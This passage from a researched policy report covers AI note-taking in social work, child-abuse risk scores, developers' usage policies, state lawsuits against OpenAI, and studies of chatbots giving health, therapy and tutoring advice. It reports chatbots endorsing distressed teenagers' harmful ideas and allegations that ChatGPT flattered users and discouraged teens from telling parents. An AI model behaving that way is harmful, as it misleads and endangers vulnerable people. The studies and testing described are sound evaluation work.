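A council may buy a note-taking tool as back-office software, but families can sometimes see it in their homes and may not want it there. A recorder on the table can change what a child is willing to say, and Bruff described children who disliked the recorder because it reminded them of police interviews. Some social workers would not use one with a person who had paranoia or schizophrenia.

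### How an error reaches someone the AI never met

Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she has stopped drinking and that her brother still drinks. The AI summary records that the mother still drinks. The social worker has had three visits that day, remembers some talk of alcohol and approves the note. A month later the social worker changes jobs. Her replacement reads the note before the first visit and looks for bottles. A manager reads both workers' notes and sees two professionals with the same concern. The concern then appears in a report to the court.

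A human makes the decision at each step, as the rules require. But the people who decide after the first step can't check the summary against the conversation, because they weren't there. Only the social worker and the mother can, and the social worker can do so only for as long as she remembers the conversation, while the mother may not know what the note says. A recording would help if somebody listened to it, but Harrington and colleagues note that staff may check only the summary when a tool writes one.

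Direct contact with the AI gives people some protection in such a case. If a chatbot told the mother she was still drinking, she could correct it immediately. Back-office use removes the risks of conversation, but it also removes this chance to correct errors, so the institution has to provide another. The simplest way is to show people the note and ask whether it is right. Social workers could do this at the start of the next visit, although they might need to withhold some passages, such as a child's account of abuse.

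People also need to know that AI is involved. From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's federal Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that only inform such decisions, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. It therefore covers back-office tools that a rule about contact would not. But a paragraph in a privacy policy will not show the mother what is in her file, and the federal Act does not generally cover state agencies such as Victoria's child protection service.

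The public seems to care more about whether someone checks the AI's work than about whether AI is used. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman, Salter and co-authors, 2026) reports how 1,127 carers in England responded to one of three versions of a story about a social care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand in the first version and checked a summary written by AI in the second. In the third, AI wrote the summary and the story did not mention a check. Carers judged this third version far more harshly on almost every measure. They rated the checked version above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. These are opinions about a story, so they show what would make people trust the process, not whether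 checking makes the records accurate.

### A score for a family

A risk score gives a professional even less to check than a summary does. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced one in 2016 for calls to its child abuse and neglect hotline. When someone reports a concern, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. A call screener sees the score and decides, with a supervisor, whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. The family never encounters the tool and may see no sign of the score until a caseworker visits.

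A screener can compare a summary with what the caller said, but she cannot check a score of 17 this way, because it combines many records that she has not read. The score also depends on which records exist. The county has more data on families that use public services than on families that pay for private treatment, so the tool has more information about poorer families' troubles.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of these decisions and interviewed the screeners. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The score and the screeners would therefore have sent investigators to different homes, and the result depended heavily on how free the screeners felt to disagree with the score. A gap does not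 by itself prove that the scores were wrong, since reported families may differ in the risks they face.

Scores can also help children. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers screening reports could see the score. Removing the tool would have left those children worse off, although they too had no direct contact with it. Back-office AI can therefore do people great good or great harm without any contact with them. This supports the AI Act's decision to treat profiling as high-risk regardless of human involvement, because the high-risk class requires testing and oversight but does not ban the tool.

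### Does the saved time go to families?

The main argument for staff tools is that they free professionals for work that only people can do. Parker reports that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. In a 37-hour week that is a little over seven hours, so a tool that moved four hours from paperwork to visits would increase contact by about half.

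Some of the most encouraging figures come from Dumfries and Galloway, where Morgan reported that a pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on administration. Staff on the pilot team, which had many vacancies, said they were keeping up with their case records for the first time in a long while. The Institute's interviewees reported a wider range of savings, from half their writing time to two or three minutes here and there. All of these figures come from people who chose the tool or volunteered to talk about it. The council trained 1,100 staff but did not make use compulsory, and about 300 now use the tool regularly, so the other 800 might save less if they used it.

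Staff may also not spend the hours they save with families. Before the pilot, the council had found that its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. If a tool saved those nine hours and staff went home on time, families would see them no more than before. That would still be worthwhile, particularly if it stopped experienced staff from resigning, since children benefit from keeping the same social worker for several years. Some social workers told the Institute that they could work normal hours for the first time in years.

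Managers could also fill the saved time with more cases. Morgan has ruled this out for his own staff but says some other areas have done it. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care law, raises the same concern in its response to the Institute's study. With a larger caseload, the tool would produce more text, and each social worker would have less time to check each note and a weaker memory of each conversation, so errors would be harder to catch.

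Social workers in several councils said they could look at a child while the child talked, because they were no longer writing. One used her spare time to message children and ask about their day at school, which no statutory form requires. Neither benefit would appear in an evaluation that counts only minutes spent on administration, and Bruff said councils' evaluations tend to concentrate on efficiency.

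AI records should also be compared with the notes social workers write themselves. A tired social worker who writes up Monday's visit on Thursday will forget things and may confuse two families. Parker suggests that AI records, used responsibly, could be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, but says there is no independent, systematic evaluation. A council could run one by recording a sample of visits with consent, having some social workers write notes by hand and others use the tool, and asking a third person to compare both sets with the audio. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, Dumfries and Galloway plans to repeat its study of how staff spend their time. That should show whether any time saved went to children and their families, but not whether the notes are accurate.

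## What do AI developers allow their customers to build?

Many companies, hospitals and public bodies that offer AI tools pay a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model, and they must follow that developer's usage policy. These policies can restrict products that legislatures have not addressed. But the developer writes the rules, interprets them and decides when to enforce them.

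### Anthropic's high-risk areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its current version effective 12 November 2026, contains the most detailed rules about tasks. It names 11 high-risk areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. A customer who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to make a recommendation in one of these areas has two main duties. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person who receives the advice, or the person the decision is about, that AI helped to produce it, but need not name Claude.

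A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. That person remains responsible for the result. Anthropic therefore generally permits support use and forbids direct action in these areas. Its policy does not define "meaningfully", so it is unclear whether a nurse who approves forty drafts in ten minutes has complied.

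Small differences in a task can decide whether it needs review:

| Area | Needs review first | Does not need review |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Telling a patient to stop a drug; interpreting test results to diagnose them | Explaining how a drug works; explaining a diagnosis that a doctor has already given |
| Healthcare access | Setting a patient's place on a waiting list | Granting a patient a place in a care programme |
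| Education | Grading an essay exam that decides who graduates | Marking a multiple-choice exam |
| Public benefits | Reducing or ending a benefit | Granting or continuing a benefit in full |

The medical area includes assessing, diagnosing and treating mental health conditions, but not general education about sleep or stress. Decisions to grant benefits and care are exempt from review only if the law allows it and the decision is wholly favourable, so a partial award still needs review. This protects claimants from wrongful refusal, the worse error, but less well from a mistaken award that they later have to repay.

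The rules now apply even to software that the public never uses. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* stated that the high-risk requirements covered only consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but this one appears to extend them. A program that ranks a hospital's waiting list for its own staff might not have been covered by the old requirements, but it now needs a qualified reviewer.

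Anthropic still exempts internal drafting, summarising and analysis that is not the final recommendation. A social worker's AI-written note would usually be exempt, even if someone later relied on it to decide where a child should live. The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory work has a similar weakness. Child protection is also not among the 11 areas, although a recommendation to a court might count as adjudication.

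Anthropic asks for supervision of machines instead of prior approval. If Claude controls a device that gives a patient a drug, a qualified person must be able to watch the device and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce the dose limits. Nobody has to approve each dose, although a qualified person would have to approve the same dose before a chatbot could tell the patient to take it. Anthropic does not explain in its policy whether a pump's choice of dose also counts as a medical recommendation. If it does, the dose would need approval too.

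### Licensed advice at OpenAI, automated decisions at Google

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI revised the policies on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November.

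OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A doctor might approve every answer, check a sample each week or only help to design the tool, and a customer could argue that any of these is enough. The clause also depends on which services local law reserves for licensed professionals, so an app that treats anxiety through conversation could break OpenAI's rule in Illinois but comply with it in another state.

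A separate clause in OpenAI's policy prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas include medicine, education, housing and essential government services. The actions include decisions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services. The clause does not require the reviewer to be licensed. OpenAI makes no general exception for favourable decisions, so a program that grants benefits automatically could comply with Anthropic's policy but violate OpenAI's.

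Both companies restrict software that infers people's emotions, though OpenAI does so only in workplaces and schools. Both make an exception for medical or safety reasons. A school could probably use such software to alert staff to a pupil in distress, as England's product standards require, but not to find out which pupils are bored. The Illinois therapy law, by contrast, forbids therapists to use AI to detect a client's emotions.

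Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) requires a human to supervise any automated decision that materially harms a person's rights in high-risk fields such as healthcare and social welfare. This covers a program that cuts off a patient's home care, but not one that only gives the patient bad advice.

Google's terms for software developers have been stricter about medicine. In spring 2025, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which govern third-party software that uses Google's Gemini models, prohibited using the models in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. They also prohibited any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The terms applied even if a doctor reviewed the output, so a tool that summarised records for clinicians could have broken them.

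Google offers separate models to health developers. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* lists automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, including in healthcare, as a prohibited use. The clause has no exception for human supervision, but its scope is unclear because it appears in a list of content intended to mislead people.

### Products for children

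A 12-year-old may not use Anthropic's own app but may use a maths tutor that another company has built on the same model. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the app is only for people over 18 and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Users can get a disabled account back by proving their age.

Anthropic's usage policy requires organisations whose products let minors talk to Claude to add safeguards suited to the product. Organisations choose most of these safeguards themselves. Anthropic's examples include age checks, content filters, monitoring and guidance for children on using the product safely. Organisations must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and follow children's privacy law.

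OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* takes a similar approach, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for the child's age, which may include filters, monitoring and escalation for high-risk conversations. Developers may not process personal data from children under 13, or under a higher local age of digital consent, unless they have first arranged for OpenAI to retain none of it. OpenAI also recommends its newest flagship models for children's products because they have the latest protections.

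Under the content rules in OpenAI's main policy, customers may not expose minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, or engage them in sexual or violent roleplay. They also may not encourage minors to diet unhealthily, shame their appearance or promote dangerous challenges to them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies who should receive an escalated case or how quickly they must respond. Neither limits how long a child may chat. New York's law will expressly forbid a chatbot to act as a child's friend and remember what the child confides, but neither company does. Anthropic bans products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, which might cover a companion that made a child feel guilty for leaving. The companies also have few rules on tutoring. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty, but neither company asks a tutor to offer a hint before the full solution.

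Google seems to have been more restrictive, at least in 2025. In *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, a developer asked how to confirm that users were 18 or older. A reply said that the age restrictions applied regardless of how the developer accessed the model, though a forum reply is weak evidence of what a contract requires.

### Do the developers follow the same rules?

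OpenAI's policy governs how other people use its services and does not commit OpenAI to involving a professional when ChatGPT answers a patient. A start-up that built a copy of ChatGPT Health on OpenAI's models, however, would have to consider whether its advice required a licence.

OpenAI and the start-up could both reply that their products only provide information, and both products might then be acceptable. But if the start-up's tool went further and told a patient to halve a dose, OpenAI could suspend the start-up's account. The usage policy provides no equivalent remedy if ChatGPT gives the same answer.

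The October 2025 version of the policy prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice without a professional, which led to viral posts claiming that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The new wording makes it clearer that the clause concerns tools for other people, so a patient who asks ChatGPT about her own rash does not break it.

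Anthropic's policy is harder to apply to a patient because it covers people who use the Claude app as well as businesses. Read literally, it requires a man who asks Claude whether to stop taking a tablet to have a qualified person review the answer before he relies on it. It has no express exception for personal use. A pharmacy that offered a Claude chatbot would need someone qualified to check such an answer, but the policy does not require Anthropic to provide a reviewer for its own app.

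Tools for clinicians raise fewer problems. If a product like Penn Medicine's Chart Hero ran on Claude or an OpenAI model, the doctor who read its summary could be the qualified reviewer.

There are reasons to treat customers differently. A developer can test and change its own chatbot, while it may know little about a customer's product or patients. A company that sells a medical adviser also invites more reliance than a general chatbot that happens to receive a medical question. But neither reason makes a wrong dose less dangerous to the patient, and both are weaker for a dedicated health feature such as ChatGPT Health. (Device regulators face much the same question about general chatbots.)

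*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the 2025 revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that disclaimers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift responsibility towards users. A wish to limit liability would explain why developers make their customers responsible for involving a professional. The rules may still protect patients, because a customer that ignores them risks losing access to the model its product depends on.

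### How the companies enforce their policies

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn them, limit their access or close their accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the new policy with the old one and finds that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. The company also says it periodically audits organisations that serve minors. If an organisation has a high rate of violations and lacks the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may first ask it to add them. Anthropic may suspend the organisation if it doesn't add them or if the violations continue.

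OpenAI also monitors use and reserves the right to audit developers who serve minors. Customers can appeal its decisions. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page.

Developers can monitor compliance with some rules more easily than others. A developer can detect a request for self-harm methods in the text that passes through its model, but it cannot easily tell whether a doctor read an answer before the patient did, because that review happens in the customer's software or clinic. Privacy rules can also make audits harder. If OpenAI retains no data from a product for young children, it has no stored conversations to examine after a complaint.

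None of the three policies includes figures on how many customers the company has audited or suspended, or how many medical products have a qualified reviewer. The misuse Anthropic cited when announcing its new policy concerned influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the review requirement changes what patients receive.

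Customers can also negotiate different terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. Neither company commits in its policy to telling the people affected about these changes.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may examine a developer's own conduct more closely than its customers'. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states rely on consumer protection law and also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance.

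The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona's complaint adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from children and teenagers. The states, which still have to prove these allegations, want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works.

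OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, but concedes that "no system can be perfect". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that in August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a few teenagers who talk to the chatbot for hours, and the allegations of serious harm may concern users like them.

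*Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Florida had already sued the company in June and Oregon followed in November. Because the eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, its published assurances could become evidence against it. Such cases can also lead companies to change their products without a final judgment. Levy reports that in August Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

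## What happens when AI deals with patients and children directly?

Illinois forbids AI therapy and Utah permits it. Which state is right depends largely on what happens when people use AI and no professional checks its replies first. Researchers have studied this for several tasks, from health advice to maths homework. Their findings depend heavily on what they measure, because an AI system can score well in a test and still leave its users no better off.

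### Health advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study from the University of Oxford, found a very large gap of this kind. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

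Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models were worse at judging urgency, choosing the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on their own. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases.

Some conversations failed from the first message because users left out details. In a sample of 30, 16 users began by giving only part of the information in their scenario. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a 2026 paper on the limits of medical language models, adds that the models often named the correct condition partway through but did not get the missing details from users or make sure that their final decisions reflected the answer. Wording also affected the advice. Two users described much the same symptoms of bleeding around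 the brain, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

The participants were imagining an illness, so the gap may be larger or smaller for people who are actually ill. Someone with a real pain can check where it hurts, but may also be frightened or too tired to type much. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, a 2026 study of 15 people who used chatbots for health information, found similar trouble outside the laboratory, where users were unsure what to tell the AI and remembered relevant details late.

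Omitted information explains only part of the problem. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 adults in Germany to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again. Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share was almost unchanged, at 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after.

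The researchers had entered the symptoms and showed participants only the results, so participants could not make ChatGPT's advice worse by forgetting a symptom. The problem was how participants used the answers. In separate interviews, some users felt overwhelmed by the amount of information or complained of generic replies. The trial took place in March 2024 and the average participant was about 31, so it is a poor guide to how an 80-year-old would fare with a current chatbot.

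### Do newer models do better?

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in the Oxford study. A model that already names the condition in 94.9% of cases has little room to improve at that task. A newer model would help users more by asking better questions and giving advice that is easier to act on.

Several tests of 2026 products suggest this remains a weakness. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, tested the product soon after its launch with 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the circumstances to obtain 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. When the text mentioned relatives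 or friends who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases tended to become less urgent.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply to a patient's first message in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they sent vague, misspelt messages from four scripted patients to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies contained home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient thought he had food poisoning, but later said he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin. None of the models had asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

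A short instruction to ask questions first removed the premature advice in all 12 cases. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines at the start. Without that instruction, the models did better when the danger was explicit, correcting eight of nine unsafe plans. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate a problem and ran each one once, so the counts do not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

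*PersonaChatBench* (2026) extends the finding to the GPT-6 generation. When a simulated patient who valued privacy and had little time asked for a focused answer, the model gave one but then stopped asking about the patient's history. More talkative patients supplied facts that the model used well. People who say little would therefore get worse help from the same model, and they may include many who are ill, young or ashamed.

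All of these tests used written or simulated patients. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients and found they did not predict how real people would fare. The 2026 tests can therefore expose a fault in a model's questions but cannot show whether its users now make better decisions than the Oxford participants did.

### Asking before answering

Google researchers tested better questioning in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), where 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five versions of an agent built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot would. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis.

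About 1,200 participants also reported a clinician's diagnosis. The researchers counted the agent as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Using a standard list of medical questions was not significantly more accurate than letting the model choose its own (77.5% against 72.1%), so the benefit seems to come from asking enough questions.

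The agent's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, and the reference diagnoses came from participants' own reports. The study did not measure whether people sought the right care afterwards. In Kopka's study, ChatGPT did not help participants do that.

Helping a patient prepare for an appointment is a more limited task, because a clinician will see the patient anyway. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with an agent that gathered context, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those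 who used the plain chatbot.

Clinicians who did not know which system they were judging rated the structured preparation comprehensive more often than the alternative (67.2% against 50.6%) and found both systems similarly safe. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so patient satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for a clinical check, and a company may not be able to tell from clinicians' approval whether patients feel helped. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed conversations from only 802, and the clinicians reviewed only completed sessions.

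*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large hospital in Sichuan, China, that examined patients' visits to doctors in more detail than either study above. The researchers offered a health chatbot to a random half of patients who had booked online with the participating doctors, then compared 11,666 completed visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

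The conversations suggest why, since the chatbot attached warnings to most of its remarks about medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually brought up medicines and tests itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, because a developer may be blamed for a harmful drug but does not pay for an unnecessary test.

The change could be good for patients, because Chinese hospitals often overprescribe, but it could also mean that some went without a drug they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which is weak evidence about their health. In a smaller survey, they reported being less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice. The chatbot affected treatment even though a doctor made every prescribing decision.

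### Referral and history-taking

Some tasks involve collecting facts for a professional. Limbic Access, a chatbot on the websites of some English talking therapy services, helps people refer themselves for treatment. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, a separate study by some of the chatbot's developers, explains that it asks for contact details and eligibility information, gives people standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and attaches the answers to the referral. The chatbot deals with patients directly, but the therapy service still assesses them.

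*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 services that introduced a self-referral chatbot with 14 that did not. Across nearly 130,000 patients, self-referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. Among ethnic minority patients, they rose by 29% with the chatbot, so it may have reached people whom the usual web form did not.

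Services were not randomly assigned the chatbot, and those that chose it may have been making other improvements. The preprint lists every author as affiliated with Limbic. More referrals will not lead to more recoveries if they only lengthen the waiting list. Still, the main risk, an unsuitable referral, is modest compared with that of medical advice because a therapist can correct it at the first assessment. The tool also predates the newest open-ended chatbots, so its results are weak evidence of how one of those would handle intake.

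Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, or AMIE, does a harder version of the task because it chooses its own questions and then discusses possible diagnoses with the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it, and spoke with the patient afterwards. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

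No supervising doctor had to stop a conversation, but doctors commented during three, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 55.

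Independent clinicians rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the doctors who saw the patients, and its treatment plans as similarly safe. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, most of the doctors who answered a survey had read AMIE's conversation with the patient before the visit, so their diagnoses were not a fully independent comparison. The study also had no control group.

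It is encouraging that none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If AMIE had spoken with the patient at each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, that rate would have meant about 40 conversations in which a doctor needed to intervene. The study therefore supports using AMIE to take histories under close supervision, but gives much less support to leaving patients alone with a list of possible diagnoses.

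### Therapy

The first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, had encouraging results (Heinz and colleagues, 2025, cited in *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health). The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group could use Therabot for four weeks while the other stayed on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31% among those with anxiety. Both reductions were considerably larger than in the waiting-list group.

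Therabot replied to patients without prior approval, but staff read the messages afterwards. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, including medical advice. A company using the chatbot without staff monitoring therefore could not assume the same safety record. Therabot also ran on older models that the researchers had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose, so its results do not carry over to ChatGPT.

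A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it receive no attention and may be disappointed. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, finds consistent short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first trial it covers, depression improved more among students who used the scripted chatbot Woebot for two weeks than among students who received only information, but anxiety did not improve significantly more.

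Comparison with human therapists is a harder test. Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with regular therapist sessions for 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with a therapist. This is a reason to see a therapist when possible, but the chatbot's smaller benefit may still be worth having for women who cannot. Critics of the Illinois and Nevada laws make this point about access.

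People without a therapist may also choose between a specialised app and a general chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. This is the right comparison for the worry that therapy laws drive people from specialised apps to general chatbots, but with about 60 people in each group, the trial could detect only a fairly large difference between the two chatbots.

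Small trials are even less suited to finding rare harms. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial of Woebot that assigned 81 adults to a version with generative AI and 79 to a scripted version. If generative replies seriously harmed one user in a thousand, they would harm a thousand people in a product with a million users, but a trial of this size would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including even one case.

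### Distressed teenagers

Much of the evidence on teenagers comes from adults posing as them. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Chatbots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion chatbots. Each teenager proposed harmful or unwise ideas and asked for support. The chatbots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals, and none opposed all the ideas it was given. Nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month.

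Longer conversations may be even riskier. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American child advocacy group, and Stanford's Brainstorm lab reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using accounts and conversations meant to resemble those of teenagers. The chatbots often handled a single explicit message about self-harm well. They did worse when signs of illness emerged gradually over many messages, as they often would with a real teenager.

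These testers were looking for failures, so their figures do not show how often a real teenager gets a bad reply. The tests also predate ChatGPT for Teens and much of this year's safety work. They can't show what a teenager does after a bad reply, either. A girl who is told that staying in her room is a good idea might do it, or might ignore the advice and go to school.

Studies of real young people have the opposite weakness of revealing little about the quality of the replies. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than 90% of those users found the advice helpful, and lawmakers who ignored this would miss why teenagers turn to chatbots. But users find it hard to judge how helpful a chatbot's advice is, and Tan and colleagues found that even adults' ratings of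 a health chatbot did not track clinicians' ratings.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 young adolescents two styles of chatbot reply to a personal problem. In one, the chatbot wrote warmly, like a friend, and in the other it was open about being a machine. More of the adolescents preferred the friendly style, and those who did tended to have more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and friends. This supports New York's concern that simulated friendship appeals most to children who are already isolated. It does not show that the friendly style harms them, since the adolescents only read sample replies and did not use the chatbot for months.

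None of these studies measures whether distressed teenagers get better or worse after a month of using a chatbot, so the case for restricting their use relies on plausible danger and observed bad replies. That may be enough to justify caution with children, but it is weaker evidence than the Oxford study provides for health advice.

### Learning maths

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with high school pupils in Turkey. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the experiment covered 839 pupils. During maths practice, some classes used an ordinary version of GPT-4, some used a tutor version that withheld direct answers, and others had no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

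| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both versions very successful. But pupils with the ordinary version often asked for the answer, so they finished the exercise without learning how to do the next one. The tutor version prevented most of the damage, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this is not evidence that it improved pupils' unaided work.

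Besides designing the tutor version to give hints, the researchers gave it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes, whereas ordinary GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong. Current models make far fewer errors in school maths, which would spare pupils some false explanations but also make copying more tempting. The experiment lasted only four sessions, so it cannot show whether pupils would eventually have learned to use the ordinary version more sensibly.

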